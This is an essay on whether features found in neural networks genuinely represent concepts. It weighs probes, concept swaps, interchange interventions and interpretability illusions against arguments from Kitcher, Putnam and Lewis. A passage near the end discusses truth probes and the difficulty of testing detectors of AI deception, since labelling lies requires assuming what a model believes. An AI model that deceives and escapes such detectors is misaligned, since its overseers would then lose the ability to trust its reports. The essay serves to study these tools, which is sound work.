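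If a network departs from a simple model on some input, a researcher can write the exception into the model and get a perfect fit. Geiger and colleagues recognise this problem, which is Fodor's puzzle again, and conclude that misrepresentation is possible only if we sometimes have reason to prefer a model that fits less well. That model might be simpler, or the larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it.

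Simplicity doesn't settle whether the pair in the damaged network means "equal" or "no greater than", because neither is much simpler. The best reason to say that the pair still means "equal" seems to be that it indicated equality before the damage. That reason is available to a theory like Shea's, which takes history into account, but not to someone who looks only at present causal roles.

### Why the account depends on prediction

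Geiger and colleagues accept a very broad notion of abstraction. If the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network that solves a task would implement every suitable algorithm for it. They respond that a match can exist without explaining much. Any match that supports the right interventions may be enough for someone who cares only about one network and a fixed list of inputs. But researchers usually see only a small sample of a network's behavior, and they want to know what it will do on other inputs or after more training.

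Suppose a child solves the picture version of the equality task with shapes and faces. If she does it by checking each pair for sameness and comparing the results, she should also succeed when one of the pairs consists of arrows pointing up or down. If she can't, she represented at best sameness within a narrower range of things, rather than sameness in general.

Geiger and colleagues cite similar predictions about language models by Huang and others, who found that locating causal variables in models helped to predict how well the models would do on variants of a task. For example, a model might have to say whether a price lies between two numbers, first with the price in Canadian dollars and then in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models were right when they fitted the new input to the procedure they already used.

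These cases support the reply that a label can be more than a short name for the causal facts. Someone who knew every weight could run the network on each new input. A list of past activations would not help with new inputs such as arrows or lira, but the label "equal" does, and it can turn out to be wrong.

Whether a label helps with prediction also depends on how the network produces the feature. We couldn't use the pair a and b to make predictions about arrows unless the earlier layers turned "up" and "down" into suitable values of x₁ and x₂. Geiger and colleagues therefore think that the maps between a network and a simple model should follow how the network works and learns. They suggest that this may be one reason to use directions, but they don't think directions will always be enough.

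### Swapping concepts in a language model

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives an example of the same test in a larger model. The model sees an image connected with Canada and, when asked for the country's capital, answers "Ottawa". The researchers want to know whether the model computes that answer from its representation of Canada or merely has the concept on a "display board". If replacing "Canada" with "Australia" in the middle of the network changes the answer to "Canberra", the later layers have probably used the country to find the capital. An answer of "Australia" would suggest that the edit only pushed a word into the output.

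*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) contains an experiment of this kind on five language models. The researchers paired fill-in-the-blank sentences that involved the same relation but depended on different concepts. They labelled each sentence's concept and derived a direction for it. They then ran the model on one sentence, removed that sentence's concept from the activations and added the concept from the other. They set the strength of the addition by measuring the second concept during a normal run, rather than by tuning it to make the swap work.

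After the swap, the other sentence's answer was among the model's ten most likely answers in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, depending on the model. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, the swap was clean, meaning the original answer had also dropped out of the top ten. Directions from an alternative method produced clean swaps in only 1.4% to 9.8% of trials.

The researchers also tried each half of the swap separately. Adding the new concept, a form of steering, made the new answer more likely but more often left the old one in place. Removing the old concept, a form of ablation, suppressed the old answer but brought the new one into the top ten in only 3.7% to 5.4% of trials. The full swap produced the most clean changes in all five models. This is good evidence that the directions carry information about particular concepts that later layers can use. But the top ten is a fairly lenient threshold, and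 in the least responsive model the new answer missed it in more than 70% of trials. The directions may capture only part of what the model uses, or the model may keep the same information elsewhere.

Another possible explanation is that any edit of the same size would disrupt the model in a similar way. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) tested for this in language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It compared swapping a few directions that seemed to carry the task with swapping the whole activation, swapping everything except those directions, and changing the same number of arbitrary directions. The paper reports that swapping the few directions produced most of the effect of the full swap.

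Both sentences in a pair ask for the same relation, so the answer the swap should produce is also the other sentence's own answer. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model looked up that answer or the swap copied it in. If the direction for "Australia" contained a little of "Canberra", adding it could make "Canberra" more likely without the model looking up any capital. The experiment with 12, 15 and 11 avoided this problem by making the predicted answer different from the one copying would produce.

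Asking several different questions about the swapped concept would also help show what a feature represents. In July 2026, Anthropic described a group of activation patterns in its language model Claude, which it calls the J-space. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but according to Anthropic it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Once the pattern for "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. If replacing that pattern with the one for "Japan" changed the capital to Tokyo, the currency to the yen and the continent to Asia, it would be hard to argue that the pattern represented only a word that tends to occur near "Paris".

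## Whether an outside observer can check a feature against the world

A researcher can compare a network with the world because she is outside the network. When she replaces Claude's pattern for "France" with the one for "Japan", she already knows that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. She can check the model's input, its activations and an atlas without relying on the model's answer. This requires much less than a God's-eye standpoint from which to compare all our words with the world. Putnam said that nobody has such a standpoint, and Rorty relied on that claim. Philip Kitcher based a defence of realism on a position like the researcher's, though he had in mind people who watch other people.

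### Watching someone use a map

Kitcher's *Real Realism* (2001) extends the ways we know about everyday objects to things nobody can observe. *Pragmatism and Realism* describes the everyday case. A woman has already led us to a building called Memorial Hall, so we know what she means by the name. We then take her to an unfamiliar part of the neighbourhood, give her a map and ask her to lead us back to the hall, telling us along the way which street or building she takes each symbol to stand for. If the map is good and she reads it well, she gets there. Kitcher says she succeeds partly because the symbols correspond to things around her and the map correctly shows how those things are related.

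We could also have checked the map by walking the route before she set out. If we had found a canal missing from the map, we could have predicted where she would get stuck. So we can test the map's accuracy without waiting to see whether she arrives. Rorty said we could never test our beliefs as a whole in this way.

Egg's *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?* sets out Kitcher's argument from everyday success to science. Kitcher starts from the claim that we couldn't explain how people manage in their surroundings unless some of their representations were accurate. He then argues that accuracy and success also go together for unobservable things, and that a representation's accuracy doesn't depend on anyone watching. He concludes that some claims of advanced science are accurate.

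Kitcher calls this the Galilean strategy, after the way Galileo persuaded people to trust the telescope. As Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, tells it, Galileo could point the instrument at a distant building and let people check what they saw by walking closer. He then argued that nothing about the heavens should make it less reliable there. Magnus turns this into a pattern of argument:

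1. A method gives correct answers wherever we can check it, right up to the limit of what we can check.
2. The reasons people have given for thinking that the limit affects its reliability are mistaken.
3. So the method also gives correct answers beyond the limit.

Magnus thinks the argument also needs a premise that gives a positive reason to expect the method to keep working. For the telescope, the reason is that the tube and glass are the same wherever we point it. He doubts there is any such reason for the rule "if a theory succeeds, it is true", because successful theories share no material or mechanism.

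### From the map to the network

When the concept is snow, the researcher can check everything she needs to. She compares h with the photograph, just as we compare a map with the streets.

Othello-GPT resembles the map-user more closely than the wolf classifier does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes this small language model, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability, although there are far too many possible games for it to memorise. Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Anyone can work out the true position by playing the moves on a real board, whatever the network predicts next.

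Goldstein and Levinstein point out, though, that a powerful probe might itself compute the state of the board from a record of the moves. A researcher therefore also needs interventions like those that refuted the account of how the adding network worked.

The woman with the map also tells us what she takes each symbol to mean, which the network can't do. Kitcher says surveyors and mapmakers built the correspondence between her map and the terrain, so she only has to rediscover it. Nobody built such a correspondence for h, so the researcher has to propose her own reading of it.

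Kitcher counts success as a sign of accuracy only when it is success at prediction and intervention, over a wide range of cases that call for fine distinctions, in tasks where mistakes lead to failure and errors don't cancel out. This rules out cases like Magnus's example of a smoker who might quit by believing that evil aliens will strike them down if they light up. The wolf and husky network does badly by this standard, since it has only two possible answers and gets 95% right by following the background, so its success is hardly any evidence that it can recognise a wolf. Othello-GPT does much better, because one misread square can make the difference between a legal and an illegal move. Its success is therefore some evidence that it keeps track of the board.

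Even impressive success doesn't show that every part of a theory or network is correct. Egg discusses Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light, which made very accurate predictions although it included an ether that doesn't exist. Kitcher calls the ether an "idle wheel", since Fresnel could have made the same predictions without it. Critics complain that we can tell idle wheels from working parts only in hindsight. This is a fair complaint about the history of physics, but researchers can test the parts of a network directly. If they disconnect u₁ from the adding network, the output stays the same.

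### Explaining success without saying "accurate"

Whitcomb (2004), in *Kitcher, Correspondence, and Success*, thinks we can explain the map-user's success without mentioning correspondence. He adapts an example from the philosopher Paul Horwich, in which Ophelia wants to get to the brook and believes that the path past the willows will take her there. She follows the path, it does lead to the brook, and so she arrives. To explain where she got the belief, we can add that she read it off a map she trusted.

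The causal explanation of the wolf classifier's 95% also doesn't use the words "accurate" or "represents". But it still depends on the fact that snow and h go together, which the researcher learned by looking at photographs. Dropping the word "accurate" loses little if we keep the comparison. Whitcomb allows that one real difficulty remains, which is that we need a theory of content to say why Ophelia's belief is about the path and the brook rather than something else.

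Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, also thinks a weaker claim is enough. He keeps the Galilean strategy and the unobservable things it supports, but not the claim that our representations match reality even approximately. The equivalent for a network would be to accept that h exists and has certain effects while leaving open whether it matches anything. That seems too cautious for the map-user, whose missing canal we could find by walking there. It is more appealing for h, since we haven't settled what h would have to match.

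### Whose categories?

Kitcher, who counts himself a pragmatist, says that observers "must presuppose categories of their own" when they describe the terrain. We see the woman walk along streets and past buildings because we already divide a town into streets and buildings. Someone watching us watch her would bring another set of categories. Kitcher also says that geologists, water sports enthusiasts and walkers might draw the edge of Manhattan in different places, and so measure its area differently, without disagreeing about any fact.

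A researcher can check whether a feature represents snow without relying on the network's success, but her check still depends on human success. She trusts her eyesight and the word "snow" because they have served people well, just as a carpenter who checks one tape measure against another trusts the second because it has worked before.

This weaker independence seems to be enough for most of what interpretability researchers want. They are trying to explain why a particular network does well, so they need a check that doesn't depend on that network's score. Human vision's long record of success is separate from the network's performance, and would stand even if the network got every animal wrong. Similarly, an examiner marking a geography paper relies on an atlas that other people made, but the mark still reflects the student's answers and not just the success of the atlas.

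Comparing a network's judgements with a researcher's isn't always enough to check a feature. If the people who labelled the training photographs mistook white sand for snow, and the researcher makes the same mistake, she and the network will agree and both be wrong. If a network became better than people at telling old snow from ice, the researcher would record its best judgements as errors. Somebody else could correct her in both cases, with a hand lens if necessary, so these are ordinary problems with evidence, though they get worse as the concept gets harder for people to judge.

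The observer may also bring the wrong categories. Li and colleagues read Othello-GPT's board well using a small neural network as their probe, but linear probes did much worse. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got linear probes to work by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so both are equally true of the board.

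A pragmatist can take this as proof that we choose the categories, but the researchers didn't choose which categories would work. Kitcher similarly says that we can divide up the world in many ways, but none of them will reveal a fountain of youth.

### "Snow" or "white lower half"

The labels "snow" and "white lower half" may both fit h on all 2,000 photographs in the two sets. A researcher could tell them apart with new pictures, such as a camel on white sand or a goat on grass below a snowy peak.

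A researcher can rule out only the labels that somebody has thought of. Egg describes a similar worry that the philosopher Kyle Stanford has about science. Elimination works when all the possibilities are known. If only three people can open the fridge, one of them doesn't like beer and you know you didn't take the last bottle, then the third person did. But physicists who asked whether light was a stream of projectiles or a vibration in a medium had left out the answer we now accept. A researcher who has ruled out "wolf", "snow" and "pale sand" may also have left out the right label without knowing it.

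Some labels will always apply to the same things, such as "snow" and "snow or a unicorn". Kitcher thinks this indeterminacy is harmless because all the candidate labels guide us equally well. That seems right for "snow or a unicorn", but not for "white lower half", since anyone who used the classifier on a beach would notice the difference between that and "snow".

Philosophers have asked the same question about words. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis describes Putnam's argument that an ideal theory could not be false. If only our intention to be right ties our words to things, almost any world contains some way of matching words to things that makes us right. A researcher faces the same problem with h in Fodor's puzzle.

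Lewis's response, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, is that some properties are objectively better candidates for us to refer to than others that would fit just as well. He calls the better ones "natural". People often generalize this into the theory that use and naturalness together fix the meaning of every word. *Against Magnetism* (2013) argues that there is no evidence Lewis held that theory.

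Lewis had other reasons to believe in natural properties. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he considers the discovery that neutrinos are not all alike. It was surprising that a natural property divides them, though we already knew that any two things belong to different classes if we are free to make up the classes. He also points out that we can make any theory look simple by inventing a word for it. If F applies to everything in exactly those possible worlds where the theory holds, the whole theory can be stated as "everything is F".

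The same trick works on labels. If we called any picture that turns h on "hish", the label "h detects hishness" would be short, perfectly accurate and useless. So a rule to prefer the simplest label that fits doesn't help until somebody specifies which words researchers may use.

It is less clear that "snow" is the more natural label. It looks more natural as a description of the world, because snow is a substance with its own chemistry, while whether the lower half of a photograph is white depends on where somebody pointed the camera. But h receives pixels, and "white lower half" looks more natural relative to that input, because the average brightness of the lower rows is a very simple function of pixels and the presence of snow is a complicated one. Lewis ranked the properties in fundamental physics as the most natural, and neither label is close to those.

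Rorty thinks that Lewis's approach begs the question. We prize the vocabulary of physics because it lets us predict and control things, and he sees no further test that would show it to be nature's own. A defender of Lewis can reply that some properties might be natural whether or not anybody can test for it. That may be a good reply in metaphysics, but it gives researchers nothing to test. Kitcher also denies that any vocabulary is nature's own, though he thinks some divisions work better than others for a creature with particular abilities and interests. For a network, this would mean asking which divisions work better for a system with its inputs and task.

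### When separate networks agree

If networks trained from different random weights end up with similar features, those features are at least not an accident of one training run or one researcher's taste. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggested that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then tested whether the same items were near neighbours in both kinds of model. Agreement rose as the language models improved, although the best scores were only about 0.16 out of 1.

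In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate the lists of numbers one model assigns to texts into those of another model, without any matched pairs to learn from. That would be impossible if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways.

A later result makes the case for convergence look weaker. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures give higher similarity scores simply because the networks are wider or deeper. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled items. Most of the apparent convergence in overall shape then disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

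Networks do agree to some extent, which is evidence against the idea that researchers merely read features into them. But this agreement does little to settle whether h represents "snow" or "white lower half". If we trained ten networks on the first set of wolf and husky photographs, all ten would probably develop something like h, because they would find the same shortcut. We would learn that the photographs favour the shortcut, but we still wouldn't know what the units represent. Language models may also agree with each other because they have all picked up our categories from text that people wrote. Vision models trained without labels or captions are better evidence, though people decided what to photograph.

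### Concepts without an answer key

An observer can check a feature for snow by looking for snow, or a feature for a board position by setting up the board. A researcher can check a feature for "true" only on questions that people have settled, and for "the model believes this" she has no list of answers to check against. If a language model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she can confirm the error with an atlas, but she can't use the atlas to find out whether some feature in the model correctly indicated Canberra while the output followed a common mistake.

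Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without an answer key. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. A probe then gave each statement a probability of being true. Nobody told the probe which answer was right. Training only lowered this quantity:

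(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalises a probe that gives both statements 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. The researchers needed an answer key to measure this accuracy and to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true".

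Properties other than truth also pass this test. If the questions are split into two groups in any way, with s = 1 for one group and s = 0 for the other, a probe that sets p(yes) = s and p(no) = 1 − s makes both terms zero. A probe for "what most people would say" or "the question mentions a city" can therefore do as well as a probe for "true". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They also added one of two irrelevant words at random to each question, and the probe learned to detect the word instead of the right answer. As in Putnam's argument, consistency hardly constrains the content.

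An alternative is to train a probe on statements whose truth we know and then use it on the rest. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both such probes and the consistency method. The probes did well on plain statements like those they were trained on, but badly on negated versions. The consistency method reached a low loss on the researchers' statements, but its accuracy was poor.

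Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" makes the statement false, but the words still belong together. A probe that detected only whether the words belong together would therefore get nearly all the plain statements right and nearly all the negated ones wrong.

These probes failed Magnus's first premise, as a telescope would if it worked in Venice but not in London. Later probes have done better. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found one direction that tracks truth in both plain and negated statements, and a second whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can separate the two directions, so part of the earlier failure came from training on plain statements alone.

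The premise about the limit of what we can check is harder to satisfy. Every statement in a training set is there because people have agreed on whether it is true, so "true" and "accepted by well-informed people" match on all of those statements. They differ only on questions that people have not settled or have got wrong. This is a definite reason to think the limit matters, and Galileo's critics had no such reason once he had dealt with their objections. Perhaps the closest equivalent to walking up to the building would be to train a model only on old texts, then test the probe on claims that people rejected at the time and later found to be true.

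To check whether a feature is a belief, we also have to say what would make it one. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The feature should be mostly accurate where we would expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't indicate that a statement and its negation are both likely. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

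The accuracy condition requires a feature to be mostly right before we call it a belief, so the realist can't then claim to have discovered that the model's beliefs are mostly right. Davidson thought the same about interpreting other people. But a feature can meet the condition and still be wrong in particular cases. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a feature could be wrong about Poland's capital but right about nearly all the others, and we could find the mistake by looking it up.

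A model may also have no information about whether a statement is true. In *The Trilemma of Truth*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) included statements about invented things to test such cases. A probe with only two labels has to classify these statements as true or false. Across 16 language models, the paper found a third kind of signal, distinct from those for true and false. It also found that the signals for true and false are not always exact opposites, although a method that relies on p(yes) and p(no) adding up to 1 assumes they are.

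An observer can check a snow detector on any photograph she can judge for herself, and a truth probe on any question that people have answered. For belief, she can test coherence and use directly, but she has to infer what the model believes from its behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to test such a detector. A false answer is a lie only if the model believed something else. Anyone who labels a hundred answers as lies has assumed what the model believed each time, so a probe that matches the labels is only as trustworthy as those assumptions.

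## Whether interventions test accuracy or only another kind of success

A researcher who has no known correct answer to check a feature's label against can still change the feature and watch what the model does. If the output changes as the label led her to expect, she counts the label as confirmed. But a correct prediction is also a kind of success. A follower of Rorty could object that we now trust the label because the researcher predicted correctly, where before we trusted it because the network answered correctly, and that we still haven't tested whether the feature is right about anything.

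A researcher's success at predicting the effect of an intervention is different from the network's success at its task, since she can correctly predict that a swap will make the network answer wrongly. The more serious worry is that her predictions can come true whichever of two labels is correct, or even when the network does nothing like what the label describes.

### Repairing the wolf classifier

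Switching h on makes the invented network answer "wolf". We would expect this if h means "wolf", but also if h means "snow" and the later layers treat snow as a sign of a wolf. These interpretations differ about what turns h on, so an experiment that only sets h by hand can't show which is right.

An intervention that repairs mistakes seems more informative. The network misclassifies 50 photographs in the first set, 25 of wolves on grass and 25 of huskies on snow. If the researcher sets h to match the animal, all 50 answers become correct and task success rises from 95% to 100%. If she sets h to match the snow, nothing changes, because h already matches the snow. This could be taken as evidence that h means "wolf" and was wrong 50 times.

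Harding's definitions seem to support this. A probe that reads h predicts "wolf" correctly 95% of the time, which is enough for Information if we set the threshold there. Use requires the researcher to make the probe less certain. She could set h halfway between on and off, and if the network then guessed, task success would fall from 95% to 50%. A wolf on grass illustrates Misrepresentation. The probe gives "wolf" a 5% chance before the repair and 95% after it, so its divergence from the truth falls from about 4.3 bits to 0.07, and the network's answer improves.

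No repairs support the label "snow", because a snow probe that reads h is already exactly right on every photograph. Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle, so the lack of repairs doesn't rule out "snow", but "wolf" looks like the better supported label.

The 50 repairs were bound to work, though, because the network answers "wolf" exactly when h is on. Setting h to match the animal therefore makes the answer correct. The same would be true of a unit that came on at random, if it alone determined the output. Harding measures improvement by performance on the task, so a label that names the right answer will do well regardless of what turns the unit on. The same circularity made h's accuracy about wolves useless for explaining the 95%.

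Harding's control condition can break the circle, but only if the researcher thinks to test for snow. Switching h on for a wolf on grass reverses the snow probe's prediction, so none of the 50 repairs qualifies. But the condition counts almost as strongly against the claim that h represents snow, since any change to h also shifts the wolf probe's output, by a divergence of about 3.8 bits. Harding suggests comparing such side effects with those of random changes of the same size. That doesn't help with a unit that can only be on or off, because only one change is possible.

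She also accepts that researchers can control for only a finite list of properties. She recommends a long list, which experts or even the model itself could help to write. A researcher whose list included the time of day and the number of animals, but not snow, would record 50 clean repairs and report that h means "wolf".

### Changing the photograph

To separate the labels, the researcher has to vary snow and animal independently in the picture and watch h. It turns off when she cuts a wolf out of a snowy photograph and pastes it onto grass, much as the Waterbirds dataset pastes birds onto new backgrounds, but stays on when she replaces the wolf with a husky and leaves the snow. The even set does the same on a larger scale. She doesn't have to look at the network's answer in any of these tests.

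This is an intervention too, but on the input. She still judges it by whether her prediction comes true, but now she predicts that h will be on when there is snow. If the prediction keeps coming true, h is accurate under the label "snow", and that success is separate from the network's success with wolves. Changing the snow can also show that it affects h, whereas a probe applied to unaltered photographs can show only that the two go together. She may still have changed something else along with the snow, such as the brightness of the lower half of the photograph.

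An interchange intervention can partly help here, because it takes the value of h from a second photograph. If h means "wolf", the network's output should match whatever animal is in the second photograph, but if h means "snow", the output should be "wolf" whenever that photograph has snow. The share of swaps that turn out as predicted is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap score for short.

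| Source of the second photograph | Swap score for "wolf" | Swap score for "snow" |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 95% | 100% |
| Even set | 50% | 100% |

The scores for "wolf" are h's accuracy about wolves in the second photographs. The choice of photographs separates the labels, and the swap also shows that the later layers follow h. A defender of "wolf" could still cite Harding's point that a swap assumes the source activation was right. When the second photograph shows a wolf on grass, the defender can say that h missed the wolf and the swap passed on the mistake. But a defender who says this about half of the even set is no longer testing the label.

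### An algorithm for every network

A researcher who intervenes on a single unit has few ways to go wrong. In a language model, she usually has to map thousands of activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm, and a computer adjusts the map until swapping activations has the predicted effects. Geiger and colleagues accept that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a match between the model and the algorithm may mean very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) formalize this worry as a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

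Their maps are invertible. Each one rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher swaps those numbers between two inputs and converts the list back into activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
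2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify the input from the activations, so the map can contain everything needed to work out what the algorithm would output after a swap. The third assumption ensures that some activations make the network produce that output. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to output the result. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

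The researchers also trained some maps, because proving that a map exists doesn't show that anybody could find it. One experiment used a network with three layers of 16 units, trained on the equality task. With linear maps, which only change the axes, the swap score for an algorithm that checks each pair separately was much lower in the third layer than in the first. With non-linear maps, which were themselves ten-layer networks, the score did not drop. So a researcher's conclusion about where the network holds the two checks would depend on which kind of map she allowed. On a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%, the most complex maps scored over 80%.

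No map scored much above 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item. When the researchers cut the training data from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, a non-linear map fitted over 99% of those 1,000, which suggests that the full lookup was too complicated for the map to learn.

In another experiment, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In one example of the task, Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to somebody, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned to do this. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to models of every size before training, when none of them could do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around step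 3,000 of training, and an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% before, during and after that.

The swaps succeed on a network that has no procedure for the task. This is a worse result for the causal-role view than anything in the wolf example, where the intervention at least targeted a unit that the network used. Putnam's argument about reference has the same form.

In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. In a further experiment, they used different names for the test and could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and a linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned what to do with particular names, while the trained model had something that worked for names in general.

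### A patch that takes another route

Restricting maps to directions avoids the theorem, but it leaves room for a different problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examine patches that replace only the part of an activation lying along one direction:

new activations = a + (p′ − p)v

Here a is the list of activations on the current input, v is a direction of length 1, p is how far a extends along v, and p′ is how far the activations on another input extend along it. Their smallest example is a network with three middle units that copies a number x to its output:

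r = x  
s = 0  
t = x

output = 0 × r + 2 × s + 1 × t

The network gets its answer from t. The unit r carries x but has no effect, like u₁ in the adding network. The unit s could affect the output but is zero on every input.

Suppose the network runs on 1, so that its units are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching t gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. If we instead patch along the direction halfway between r and s, the units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also succeeds completely, even though it doesn't change t, the unit that normally determines the output.

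A probe would also read x perfectly from this direction, because r carries x. So the direction passes a test of information because of r and a test of causal effect because of s, but it has no part in how the network copies numbers. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which a patch activates a "dormant" pathway.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model works out who received something. A typical sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". Earlier work had traced how the model passes on which name came first, and had found no significant role for a block of 3,072 units in layer 8. They nevertheless searched that block for a direction that would change the answer from "Mary" to "John". The block passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions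 can't affect anything later. They compared the direction they found with one from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
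| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "connected part" is what remains without the part that can't affect later layers. A figure above 100% in the middle column means that, on average, the patched model scored the wrong name above the right one. The direction in the block lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model. We would expect both results if the patch worked by combining a part like r with a part like s. The direction in the running total kept nearly all its effect without its disconnected part.

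Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the connected-part test to t, the unit that everyone agrees does the copying. The output depends only on 2s + t, so raising t by 2 and lowering s by 1 changes nothing, and part of the t direction is therefore disconnected. They calculate that patching only the connected part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the test would wrongly reject t.

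The same calculation gives 2.6 for the direction between r and s, so the supposed illusion keeps more of its effect than the real direction does. If we first stretch each connected part to length 1, as the formula for a patch requires, both directions give the full 5. Wu and colleagues expected stretching to worsen the problem for t, but in this network it removes the problem. With or without stretching, the test can't identify t here, because only one combination of the three units affects the output. In GPT-2 the connected part has up to 768 dimensions, so directions can differ in more ways that the test could detect.

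Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch in the block changed only 4.2% of answers, though the model gets 91.6% right, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. They object to the other measure because if the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, that would count as removing about half of the preference, even though the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the same signal, so a part matters if patching it removes half of the preference, even if that patch can't change the answer alone. In a related experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably complain that such a direction might only make the model return the other input's answer.

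When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got swap scores of about 4% in the block and 70% in the running total, so the two groups largely agree about what happens in GPT-2 but disagree about what to call it. Wu and colleagues view the small network as copying its input in more than one way, much as x − x + x does. Makelov and colleagues concede that redrawing the small network's axes could let the direction between r and s take over the role of t. But they point out that doing this in a real model would mean mixing activations from separate components, such as the block and the running total.

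In explaining the network's success, what we call s matters less than which path the network uses. On ordinary inputs s is always zero, so it doesn't explain why the network copies numbers correctly. A patch that works through s shows what the network could do in a state that no input produces.

### Activations that no input produces

Interventions often create activations that the network would not produce naturally. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider two units whose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that exhaustive swapping will produce points outside the natural shape unless that shape is a box whose sides line up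 with the units.

They also measured the distance between natural and altered activations for three common methods: adding an average difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by a computer search. With all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues don't infer that the published results are wrong. Whether a change does harm depends on the claim being tested. A change that later layers ignore is harmless to a claim about the output, but a change may do harm if it opens a pathway the model doesn't normally use or alters behaviour in a situation the researcher hasn't tried.

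This can easily happen with the repairs to the wolf classifier. Suppose the layer has a second unit that turns on exactly when the picture shows grass. Snowy pictures then give (1, 0) and grassy ones give (0, 1). Repairing a wolf on grass gives (1, 1), and repairing a husky on snow gives (0, 0). No photograph in either set produces these combinations, so all 50 repairs are unnatural. They are harmless if later layers depend only on h. But if some later unit responds when both units are on, a repair that turns both on also tests that later unit.

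Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which they present as a first step. They add a penalty to the computer's search for a map to keep the altered activations closer to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion weights, this reduced the divergence without lowering the swap score. On artificial tasks, a version applied only to the directions that affect the output made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs.

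### Which restrictions have a reason behind them

Defenders of interventions can answer these objections by restricting the maps and tests they allow. But if the only reason for a restriction is that it gives results researchers like, it will not reassure anyone who suspects that "represents" is a name for what we find useful.

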